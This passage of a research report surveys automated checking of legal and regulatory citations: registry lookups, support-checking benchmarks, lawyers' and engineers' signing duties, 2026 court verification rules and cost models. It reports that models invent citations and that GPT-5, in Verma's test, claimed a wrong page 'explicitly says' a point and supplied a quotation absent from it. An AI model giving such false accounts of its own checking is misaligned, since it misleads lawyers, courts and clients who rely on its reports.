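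At least two of the four flags were right, but four are too few to establish Ovcharov's claim that a dense graph is a high-precision detector of invented numbers. Looking up the legislation would have avoided the mistake about Article 210, so a firm that can get the official text has little reason to use a graph of court citations as its registry.

A number beyond the end of a code is the easiest case, provided the registry has the latest version. If the number falls in a gap inside the range, the next step is to search older editions. Section 1904.12 of OSHA's rules is missing from the current text, but it once contained definitions, and OSHA later reused the number for a rule on musculoskeletal disorders, which it deleted in 2003. A model that cites 1904.12 today may be drawing on one of those texts. If no edition contains the number, as with Article 261, someone may have to find the law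 that amended the code. The user needs to replace the citation in any case, but the reason the number is missing matters if the question concerns an event before a repeal.

Registries can also contain provisions that do not exist. The program that built the dense graph made extraction errors, so the graph listed 356 articles of the Ukrainian constitution, which has only 161. An invented constitutional article could have matched one of the false entries. The sparse graph had no constitutional entries, and the checker counted every constitutional citation as found without looking it up.

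The extraction step also missed most laws outside the 16 main codes, so a model could invent an entire law without affecting its score. This was the most common kind of invention in the Thai tests. The rate of 0.1 to 1.1 percent is therefore probably too low as an estimate of all fabrication in these answers.

Tests with planted errors can also make a checker look better than it is. In a separate experiment, Ovcharov trained a small model to tell original citations from altered ones, and it was right 99.7 percent of the time. But about a quarter of the altered citations had article numbers between 9000 and 9999, higher than any in a Ukrainian code, and about half cited the wrong code. A buyer would learn more about whether a checker works from errors like the off-by-one article numbers in the Saudi test.

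### What a result can certify

A useful certificate for a citation to 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1) would record that the provision appeared in the eCFR's text for a given date, and when the program ran the check. Without the registry's name and both dates, nobody can tell later whether the check covered the right law. A saved copy is also worth keeping. Routine maintenance overwrote the Ukrainian sparse graph, so Ovcharov could not rerun the original check.

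The certificate for a standard may have to be narrower. It can confirm that a catalogue lists the edition and that a regulation adopts that edition, while marking the clause as unchecked.

If a cited provision is missing from a complete registry, that is a good reason to hold back the document, since no reader could find the cited text either. It doesn't prove that a model invented the citation, because a person may have mistyped a digit. Finding the provision in the registry justifies much less confidence, because nearly all the wrong citations in the Colombian test were to real sources.

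## Checking that the source supports the claim

A support check starts with a real authority and a sentence that cites it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, define the task for court decisions as a function V of a source text D and a claim C:

V(D, C) = 1 if D supports C, −1 if D contradicts C, and 0 if D does neither

Suppose the source is OSHA's paragraph on reporting deaths, 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1). The claim that an employer must report a death within eight hours gets a 1 because the paragraph supports it. The same claim with 24 hours gets a −1 because the paragraph contradicts it. The claim that the employer must also notify the worker's union gets a 0, usually called "not found", because the paragraph does not mention unions. A contradicted claim needs rewriting, but a claim marked "not found" may still be true and only need a different source.

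A source can cover the same topic as a claim without supporting it. Paragraph (a)(2) of the same rule gives employers 24 hours to report a hospitalization. A search program would rank it as an excellent match for the false claim that employers have 24 hours to report a death, because the wording is so similar. Court opinions are harder to check, because a judge may discuss one doctrine for twenty pages and state the rule on only one.

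The result also depends on how much text D includes. For example, OSHA's exemption for most highway accidents is not in the paragraph that sets the eight-hour deadline.

### Agents that have to find the text

Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models do not always invent fewer cases. They also built LePhantomCite, a benchmark that tests whether AI can catch citation errors. The AI must find each source and judge whether it supports the claim. Of the benchmark's 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are statements of what a case decided, written by language models for *Large Legal Fictions*. The researchers checked these statements in Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

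Five models worked as agents, meaning programs that choose their own next step. Each agent kept a list of every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt and marked each one correct, hallucinated or pending. It chose an action, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web, opening an opinion or searching for words inside it, and then updated the list. It repeated this up to 30 times.

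In one excerpt, a brief cited pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* for two short quotations. GPT-5 looked up page 608 and found nothing, then tried page 599, where the case begins. It found both phrases in the opinion, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. By step 28, it had confirmed the quotations but still listed the page reference as pending. A web result had placed one of the phrases on page 605, which suggested that the brief's page reference was partly wrong, but GPT-5 drew no conclusion from it.

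The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program, running the model Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, agent | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

At these rates, for every 100 errors, GPT-5 would find 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20. A firm that chose GPT-5 would therefore catch about 21 more errors but would also have to read about 100 more false alarms. The two systems use different models and different surrounding software, so the test cannot show which causes the difference in results.

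| Type of error | Recall, GPT-5 agent | Recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | Recall, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and number do not match | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

Some of these figures are better than they would be in practice because of how the researchers planted the errors. They gave the invented cases reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a checker could recognize many of them without a lookup. The figures for misrepresentation may also be too high. Of the 416 misrepresentations in the benchmark, about 258 probably come from *Large Legal Fictions*, where a model had guessed a holding from little more than a citation. Such guesses are often about the wrong subject, which is easier to notice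 than a single changed condition.

Pinpoint citations were hard partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Better access to commercial databases would help with that, but not with judging whether the cited page supports the claim.

CourtListener also returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test, many of which use Westlaw's or Lexis's private numbering. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of these citations as hallucinated, GPT-5 25.0 percent and Claude Code about 11 percent. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them in other ways, such as by finding a later ruling that cites the same case. It left 33 pending, which is the right result when a registry is incomplete. Claude Code searched for the opinion by its content. That finds the case but doesn't check its number, so a wrong Westlaw number attached to a real case could pass.

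GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5 percent of the excerpts. The researchers attributed 36.7 percent of its missed errors to this, and another 30.6 percent to lapses such as stopping early or overlooking a quotation. GPT-5 also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7 percent of the excerpts, usually after a search had failed. A higher step limit would probably raise both recall and cost. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps on excerpts with about 3.5 citations each. At that rate, checking the longest brief in the collection, which has more than 1,000 citations, would take over 4,000 steps.

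Some apparent false alarms were real errors. The agent had found more than ten mistakes by lawyers in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d" for "276 F.3d", and the researchers corrected the answer key.

### The right case and the wrong page

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 configurations of 13 models on citations from court opinions and legal briefs. The models did not have to search for the source. They received a passage with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. They had to answer whether the source supported the passage and explain why. To create bad citations, Verma replaced the case with another one or changed only the page number.

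| What Verma changed | Recall, court opinions | Recall, briefs |
|---|---|---|
| The case, to an unrelated one | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| The case, to another one cited in the same opinion | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Only the page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

One passage quotes a decision about a casino's bond offering, *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, to support the point that courts must read statements in context. The quotation is on page 364. Verma changed the page number to 371, a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, wrote that the case "explicitly says" that context matters, and gave a quotation that is not on page 371.

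GPT-5 made a false statement of this kind about roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. In another example, it quoted more of a famous Supreme Court sentence than the passage had, probably from its training data, since the sentence was not on the page it was given. An explanation like this is worse for a lawyer than no explanation, because it describes a comparison with the page that would have failed if GPT-5 had made it.

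An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. When the passage contained a direct quotation and GPT-5 accepted the wrong page, the quoted words were missing from that page 92 percent of the time. The search would need to allow for brackets and omitted words. A sensible checker would run this search first and use a language model only for paraphrased claims.

Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appear on the page, to judge that page rather than the whole case, and to avoid writing "expressly states" unless the words are there. Recall on wrong pages rose for every model, but so did the false positive rate. The table shows results for court opinions.

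| Model | Recall, before | Recall, after | False positive rate, before | False positive rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5% | 82.6% | 43.7% | 64.2% |

Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more suspicious in general but no better at telling good citations from bad. That fits GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but understates the improvement in Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages while flagging only one point more of the good citations. Opus still missed nearly half of the wrong pages, but its flags were more likely to be right than the other models'.

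Newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than the older GPT-5, and Opus caught fewer than two smaller Claude models. Some of the misses may have been correct answers, because a changed page can still support the claim by chance. Three legal analysts labeled a small sample, and on average their labels matched Verma's for 88 percent of the citations from court opinions and 84 percent of those from briefs.

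A wrong page is also one of the less harmful errors, because the case still supports the claim on another page. The 37 to 61 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often models catch misrepresentations. It matters because models accepted a page on the grounds that it came from the right dispute, and they could make the same mistake with a claim that no page of the opinion supports.

### When the model gets the whole opinion

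Demir and Canbaz report much higher scores. Their benchmark, PARCEL, is modeled on the short explanations that American lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A language model wrote 849 supported claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and then distorted them in seven ways. Of the resulting 3,396 claims, a quarter are supported, half are contradicted and a quarter are not found.

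Seven models labeled each claim with the full text of the opinion provided. Gemini 3 Flash was right 97 percent of the time, and only Llama 3.3 70B scored below 90 percent. The table gives the models' average accuracy on each distortion.

| Distortion | Correct label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A condition changed, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Contradicted | 97% |
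| The outcome reversed | Contradicted | 96% |
| A name or statute swapped for another in the opinion | Contradicted | 91% |
| The majority's holding credited to the dissent, or the reverse | Contradicted | 86% |
| A plausible detail added | Not found | 81% |
| An argument added that the court never discussed | Not found | 80% |
| A precedent added that the opinion never cites | Not found | 72% |

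The models were better at detecting claims that the opinion contradicted than claims that it did not contain. Across all seven models, 4.3 percent of the contradicted claims were accepted as supported, compared with 15.4 percent of the claims missing from the opinion. Llama accepted 48.8 percent of the missing claims. Even Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.5 percent of all the bad claims.

Some of the hardest claims were true but not stated in the opinion. One claim described a defendant's violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. That is what the section covers, but the opinion gave only its number. Most models accepted the claim, which Demir and Canbaz count as an error because the models relied on outside knowledge. A practicing lawyer might well accept it too, but relying on outside knowledge becomes dangerous when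 that knowledge is wrong or out of date, as it could be if the legislature has amended the section.

PARCEL's scores are higher than LePhantomCite's partly because the model does not have to search, so it cannot run out of steps or mistake a gap in CourtListener for an invented case. But Verma also supplied the text, and recall there was far lower, so the kind of error must matter too. PARCEL's contradicted claims conflict with a sentence somewhere in the opinion, and a model can detect the error by finding that sentence. When Verma's citations give the wrong page, the claim is still true of the case, so no sentence contradicts it. PARCEL would count many of those citations as supported because it tests only whether the opinion contains the claim, not on which page.

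Gemini's first place also calls for some caution. Demir and Canbaz used Gemini 3 Flash to collect the sample claims from real briefs. The paper does not state outright that the model also wrote the benchmark's claims, but if it did, its own distortions may have been easier for it to detect. The paper also describes no review of the labels by lawyers.

Ordinary use probably involves a larger share of the errors that models tend to miss than PARCEL does. For *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a legal expert labeled claims from AI answers about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. Of the 838 valid claims, the legal text supported 579, contradicted 31, and neither supported nor contradicted 228. Missing support was about seven times as common as contradiction, while PARCEL has twice as many contradicted claims as unsupported ones. If the bad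 claims given to PARCEL's seven models had the same mix as in the legal benchmark, the models would accept about 14 percent of them on average, compared with 8 percent in PARCEL.

Only eight PARCEL claims fooled all seven models, so Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several checkers, though they did not test this. In the Colombian experiment, a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best model alone, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. It may work better to have one strong model check every claim and a second model review only the claims the first accepted. That would catch more errors but add the second model's false alarms.

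None of the three tests includes the models that did best in the Thai experiments, such as Claude Fable 5.1. Current checkers may therefore do better than the ones tested, although Verma's results show that a newer model is not always a better checker.

### Statutes and regulations

All three tests concern case law, and Verma explicitly excluded statutes and regulations. Finding the cited passage is much easier in legislation, because section and paragraph numbers are part of the free official text and a program can fetch the exact paragraph that a draft cites. But reading that paragraph correctly may be harder, because its meaning often depends on definitions and exceptions elsewhere.

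Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *CLAIMGATE*. Their system checks claims spoken in a conversation, such as a traffic stop, against 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas law and summaries of federal rulings. The claims come without citations, so the system has to find the relevant provisions. A small model then restates the claim as a plain rule, picks one of the provisions or none, copies the deciding words and states whether the provision matches the claim. Ordinary code turns that answer into a verdict of supported, contradicted or not covered.

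The system was right on 80.1 percent of 141 test claims. It made five errors that Forcha and colleagues count as serious, meaning that it called a true claim false or a false claim true. If any verdict other than "supported" counts as a flag, their figures imply that the system flagged about 95 percent of the claims that were not supported and about 12 percent of those that were. That is good for a model small enough to run on a home computer, but the researchers wrote the claims themselves, and the test covers only one area of law.

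Serious errors rose from five to fifteen when the model saw only the 75-word chunk that the search had found instead of the whole section. The change made no difference on 148 claims about allergies, which the system checked against medical guidance, because a paragraph of guidance usually makes sense by itself. Anyone who builds a support check for statutes should therefore give the model at least the whole section.

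The order of the steps also mattered. When the researchers asked the same model for a verdict directly, it made 13 serious errors, mostly by calling true claims false when they contained words such as "can't" or "only". A larger model was slightly more accurate overall but also made 13 serious errors, often by being too literal. For example, it rejected the claim that Florida's legal limit for drunk driving is 0.08 because the statute calls 0.08 an "unlawful blood-alcohol level".

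COLIEE, a competition in legal text processing, sets a similar task using Japanese bar exam questions about whether the Civil Code supports a statement. One entry, described in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), had to find the right articles among 725 before answering yes or no. It was right on 79.3 percent of 82 statements, where guessing would score about 50 percent. According to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), the competition allows only open models released before a cutoff date, so its results lag behind those of the best models.

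*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic checker with two people trained in law on 148 statements about legal rules and contracts. The checker flagged poorly supported statements with 88 percent recall and 80 percent precision. The checker was much less reliable at explaining what was wrong. Its labels (supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited) agreed only weakly with the human ones.

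One flagged statement, that a marketing agreement does not address intellectual property, had a citation to a clause on revenue sharing. No single clause could support that statement, because a reader must read the entire agreement to confirm that something is missing. The same applies to a memo that cites one section to show that a law sets no deadline.

Qian and colleagues also found that a program can make its answers worse by acting on such flags. Their normal setup shows the checker's verdicts to the reader and leaves the answer unchanged. When they made the program rewrite any answer in which the checker approved less than 95 percent of the claims, the share of correct and properly cited answers fell from 70.8 to 48.1 percent. The program had rewritten almost everything, and the answers got worse with each round. The system in *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026)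 flags a claim that ignores a word of obligation or exception in the cited article, but leaves the claim unchanged because a rewrite could replace one distortion with another.

### Cross-references and tables

Even a whole section may not be enough to check a claim against, because it may refer to other provisions that affect its meaning. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) counts 79 internal cross-references in the GDPR's 99 articles and 85 in the 76 articles of South Korea's data-protection law. A support check can add the text these references lead to, but only if it recognizes them. A program described in *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) found 196 of the GDPR's references and missed 36, about one in six. Most of the missed references had unusual wording. If one of them led to an exception, the check would not take that exception into account. The two papers evidently count references differently,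 since their totals for the GDPR are so far apart.

In *AI-Voyager* (2026), a system for questions about legislation, the checker's instructions require numbers, dates, jurisdiction, legal force and exceptions to match the source. Checking these details is a better test than general similarity, and real drafts contain errors in each of them. An engineer could use almost the same list for a building code, replacing the date with the edition.

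None of these tests includes a table from a building code. In the Chinese table on concrete cover, the row for category IIb gives 35 mm for a beam, and a note adds 5 mm if the concrete is weak. The correct cover for a weak concrete beam is therefore 40 mm, a number that isn't in the row. To judge a claim like this, the checker has to pick the row and column, apply the note and add the two numbers, which repeats the engineer's calculation.

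The older models tested in AECBench often got such questions wrong even when given the table. For common tables, a firm could avoid the problem by having an engineer write the rows and notes once into a small program that calculates the required value. The language model would then only need to extract the beam's category and concrete grade from the draft, and a person could quickly check both.

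## Whether automated checking is reliable enough for a licensed professional to sign

A lawyer who signs a brief or an engineer who seals a drawing attests to work done beforehand. A citation checker can do some of that work, but how much the signer can leave to it depends partly on its error rates and partly on what the law requires the signer to do personally.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

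In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, a duty that the lawyers in Mata breached. Lawyers must also follow state rules of professional conduct, most of which are based on a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA). In July 2024 the ABA applied its model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the opinion as covering competence, confidentiality, communication, candor, supervision and fees.

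Under the duty of competence, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on some of them and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract. The duty of candor is stricter. It forbids false statements of law to a court, so the ABA expects lawyers to review AI output, including the citations, before they file it.

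The supervision rules cover work that a lawyer delegates, and the lawyer remains responsible for the result. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of one of these rules from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", a word that can also describe software. If responsibility could pass to a program, which has no license to lose, a court or client would have nobody to hold to account.

A New York case, *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, shows how these duties combine. A lawyer admitted in 2024 used AI to write a brief and did not check it. Her supervisor believed the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, and told the judge that he did not know how to use AI. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), the judge found that both lawyers and the firm had breached the duty of competence, and that the supervisor and the firm had also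 failed to supervise. The supervisor's position was worse because he did not understand the tool, since he was supposed to know that its citations needed checking.

Judges have also not been persuaded by accuracy rates. In one appeal, a lawyer told the court that 90 percent of his citations were accurate, and in another case a lawyer argued that "only" 14 of 60 were invented, but neither argument succeeded. A firm that buys a checker with a 90 percent success rate should not expect that rate to protect it.

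The New York State Bar Association has since adopted *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The document, approved on October 31, has separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, supervising "automated systems", and AI agents with authority to act.

### What an engineer's seal certifies

An engineer's seal certifies that a licensed engineer was in responsible charge of the work. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, the association of American licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign documents not prepared under their direction and control.

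Florida's rule on responsible charge requires an engineer to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt about his or her proficiency. Suppose an automated checker confirms that a drawing correctly cites Table 8.2.1 for 40 mm of concrete cover. An engineer who saw only the checker's result, and never read the table, couldn't explain that the figure is 35 mm plus 5 mm for weak concrete, and so would not meet the requirement even though the drawing is right.

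In Case 24-02, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer who had used AI drafting tools to produce design documents and had reviewed them only lightly. The documents left out safety features that local regulations required. The board objected to the light review but not to the use of AI tools. The new verification rules described next concern court filings, so engineers still depend on these general duties.

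### The 2026 rules on verifying citations

The table gives the position as of December 5, 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, Rule 2.515 | In force since June 15, 2026 | Cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited" |
| California, SB 574 | Signed September 30, 2026 | An attorney has "personally verified" each citation |
| California, professional conduct rules | Proposed, comments open until January 12, 2027 | In the June draft, no authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context |
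| Texas, Rule 13 | Preliminary approval June 26, 2026 | Citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated" |
| Tenth Circuit | Adopted November 2026, penalties from the start of 2027 | A human has verified all authorities and quotations |

*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, No. SC2026-0673, 2026) applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. Under the rule, a signer vouches for "good grounds" only to the best of his or her knowledge, but the statement about authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who used a good checker and still filed a false citation has therefore made an untrue statement to the court, though the judge can consider the lawyer's care when deciding on a sanction. An accompanying order bars Florida's lower courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use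 or certify accuracy.

California's new statute, SB 574, requires lawyers to tell the court when they used generative AI for a document they submit. It also bars them from delegating "the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026).

An earlier version of SB 574 required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but the legislature removed "read and" in a late change, as Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) shows. A lawyer could now argue that running an automated checker and studying its report counts as verification. The word "personally" makes that argument risky, and no court can have tested it yet. Unlike federal Rule 11, the statute also lets a lawyer avoid sanctions by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days even if the judge raised the problem.

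The State Bar of California is separately rewriting its conduct rules. The first draft said that a lawyer must "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any AI output used for a client, as quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The second draft, in the State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks for professional judgment in general but for verification only of legal authorities, including those cited to clients and other parties as well as to courts. Lawyers would therefore have to verify the authorities in private memos, which no opposing lawyer checks. The State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments for comment again, so they are not yet binding.

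Under the Texas rule, a signer would represent that he or she has verified the filing's accuracy. The Supreme Court of Texas explains in a comment in *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) that the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret real authorities. An optimistic reading of a real case would therefore not break the rule, though attributing an invented holding to that case would. The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1 and reserved the right to change it first. Demir still described it as a proposal later that month, so a Texas lawyer should look for the final order before relying on this wording.

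The federal appeals court in Denver explicitly asks for a certificate of human verification. From January it can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document or dismiss the appeal, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require independent verification of AI-generated citations and evidence. New York's Part 161, in effect since June 1, includes a model rule requiring lawyers to "independently ensure" that a filing contains no fictitious material, but each judge decides whether to adopt it.

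The Tenth Circuit's wording requires a person to do the verifying, so even a perfect automated checker would not satisfy the rule by itself. Florida's rule is about the result, so a lawyer there who cited a case correctly without opening it has complied with the line about authorities, though perhaps not with the duty of competence.

### Forty citations and two errors

Suppose a professional is about to sign a report with 40 citations, two of which misrepresent a real source. A support checker flags 60 percent of bad citations and 13 percent of good ones. Those rates are close to GPT-5.4's on wrong page numbers in Verma's test. The citation and error counts are assumed.

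The checker can be expected to produce

2 × 0.60 = 1.2 correct flags

38 × 0.13 = 4.9 false alarms

which makes about six flags, of which about one is right. If the checker's misses are independent, it catches both errors with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. It catches exactly one 48 percent of the time and neither 16 percent of the time. A professional who corrects only what the checker flags will therefore sign a report with at least one misrepresentation in almost two cases out of three.

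Before the check, 5 percent of the citations were bad. Of the 34 or so that pass, 0.8 are expected to be bad, or 2.4 percent. The check therefore cuts the risk for each citation by about half, which is useful to the signer but far from a guarantee that the citation is correct.

Independence between errors is also an assumption. Two errors in the same report may come from the same model and involve the same exception, in which case a checker that misses one will probably miss the other. In the extreme case, it catches both 60 percent of the time and misses both 40 percent of the time.

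The next table repeats the calculation for a stronger checker, whose rates are assumed, and for an existence check with a complete registry.

| Check | Recall | False positive rate | Expected flags | Of which right | Catches both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support checker | 60% | 13% | 6.1 | 1.2 | 36% |
| Stronger support checker | 90% | 5% | 3.7 | 1.8 | 81% |
| Existence check alone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

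The stronger checker is much more pleasant to use because half of its flags are right, but it still leaves an error in 19 percent of such reports. A firm that signs 50 of them a month would send out nine or ten with a misrepresentation. To catch both errors 99 percent of the time, a checker would need a recall of 99.5 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on Demir and Canbaz's benchmark, caught 96.5 percent of the bad claims when given the full opinion. At that rate, it would catch both errors 93 percent of the time.

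The existence check misses both errors because the sources are real. If its registry lacked a tenth of the good authorities, it would raise about four flags, all false alarms, and a signer might feel reassured after clearing them. The same check would do very well if the two errors were invented provisions. But Demir notes that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database on October 19, 2026, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

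### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Catching more errors usually means reviewing more good citations, and Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* measures this trade-off. When the right holding was missing, the generative models still chose a holding 38 to 86 percent of the time. Jev did so only 30 percent of the time, but it also abstained on 26 percent of the answerable questions.

Jev is a decision model, which gives each option a probability, so a user can control how cautious it is by setting a threshold on the probability of "none of these". The other three decision models in the study were not cautious by default, and chose a wrong holding in 41 to 61 percent of the questions without a right one. One of them, Perplexity's pplx-decider, almost never abstained unnecessarily (1.8 percent) and matched the best generative model on the original questions at about a fifty-fifth of the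 cost.

Demir then paired a generative model with a decision model. Under the agreement rule, the system accepts the generative model's answer only if the decision model picks the same option. Otherwise it sends the question to a person. The results below are for Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider, on 3,720 questions.

| System | Correct | Wrong citation | Unnecessary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 78.5% | 18.4% | 3.0% |
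| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 78.0% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

The rule halved the number of wrong citations and added only about 1 percent to the cost of running the models. It mostly replaced those wrong citations with extra reviews. The review column understates the work because it counts only questions that had a right answer among the options. When the system flags a question without one, the study reasonably counts that as correct, but a lawyer still has to find the authority.

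To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, Demir gives each system a cost:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here k is how many unnecessary reviews one wrong citation is worth. Applied to the table, the formula gives these costs per 100 questions.

| k | Gemini alone | With the agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The agreement rule is the better choice if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a wasted lookup (k > 1.1). At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models was even stricter, sending more than half of the questions to a person and reducing wrong citations to about 2 percent or less.

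Nobody has measured k for legal work, and the three values are illustrations. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm should choose it, since a vendor does not bear the consequences of a wrong citation. The study is also a limited guide to checking a finished draft, because the models saw a passage and a list of possible holdings but not the cited opinion. It also leaves out other ways an authority can fail besides a missing holding. For example, a real case may have been overruled.

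The same weighting applies to the report with 40 citations. After the signer deals with the six flags, 34 citations remain, with an expected 0.8 errors among them. Assuming that opening and reading a source takes ten minutes, reading all 34 takes a little under six hours. Reading them is worthwhile if avoiding one missed error is worth more than 34 / 0.8, or about 42 readings, which is seven hours of work. With the stronger checker, the threshold is about 180 readings, or 30 hours.

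A false citation that is discovered will usually do a lawyer more damage than losing seven hours of work, since answering a judge's order can take that long before any penalty. Many errors are never discovered, however. If only one in ten were, the damage from each discovered error would have to exceed 70 hours of work to make the reading worthwhile, and a firm that counted only its own losses could decide to skip it. Professional duties rule out that calculation. A tenant whose lawyer misstates the housing statute is harmed whether or not anybody notices, and an engineer who cites the wrong clause may harm people who never hired the engineer.

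### People also miss errors

One argument for automated checks is that people miss errors too. The GPT-5 agent found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made and missed in federal appeal briefs from before ChatGPT. The Australian department that checked Deloitte's references by hand marked the same report number as wrong in some footnotes and right in others. UNC Law Library, which is not enthusiastic about AI in legal research, accepts that automated citation checkers can help when used alongside finding and reading the case.

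Few studies have measured how well people catch misrepresented legal citations. The nearest comparison is the test on Chinese national standards, in which two experts and three trained students found 83 percent of the planted errors and the best model found 52 percent. Those reviewers were taking part in a study, and a tired associate working late at night may well do worse.

Suppose a signer's own reading catches 83 percent of misrepresentations. Alone, the signer catches both errors in the 40-citation report 69 percent of the time. If the signer reads everything and also uses the checker with 60 percent recall, and their misses are independent, an error survives only if both miss it:

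0.17 × 0.40 = 0.068

Together, the full reading and the checker then have a recall of 93 percent, and they catch both errors 87 percent of the time. Adding even a mediocre checker to a full reading is a real improvement.

The gain disappears if using the checker makes the signer careless enough that their own recall falls from 83 to about 58 percent. That could easily happen to someone who skims whatever the checker has passed. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight with or without a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events it had not pointed out, and sometimes followed its advice even when other instruments correctly contradicted it. A signer whose citation checker leaves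 34 citations unflagged is similarly at risk of missing errors among them.

Training and written policies may not be enough to prevent fabricated citations. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a junior lawyer and her two supervisors had attended a course on the ethics of AI before she filed invented citations. The firm then restricted AI use to a single product, but it emerged that she had broken the policy and drafted at least ten filings with hallucinations, according to the New York State Bar Association. A technical safeguard would have been harder to ignore. For example, software could block a filing until someone has opened each cited source. That would show only that the sources were opened, but it would at least put the text in front of the person who signs.

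Two models may also miss the same error. The agreement rule still let through wrong citations in 9.4 percent of questions because both models had picked the same wrong holding. In the example Demir prints, all six generative models chose the same replacement. The Colombian test found a similar pattern. Prior knowledge is one possible cause. Given only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage, the strongest models picked the right holding about three times in four. A model that has learned what a case usually stands for may miss that the cited page says something else. A second check by a person with the page open is valuable because people have a different weakness, mainly fatigue.

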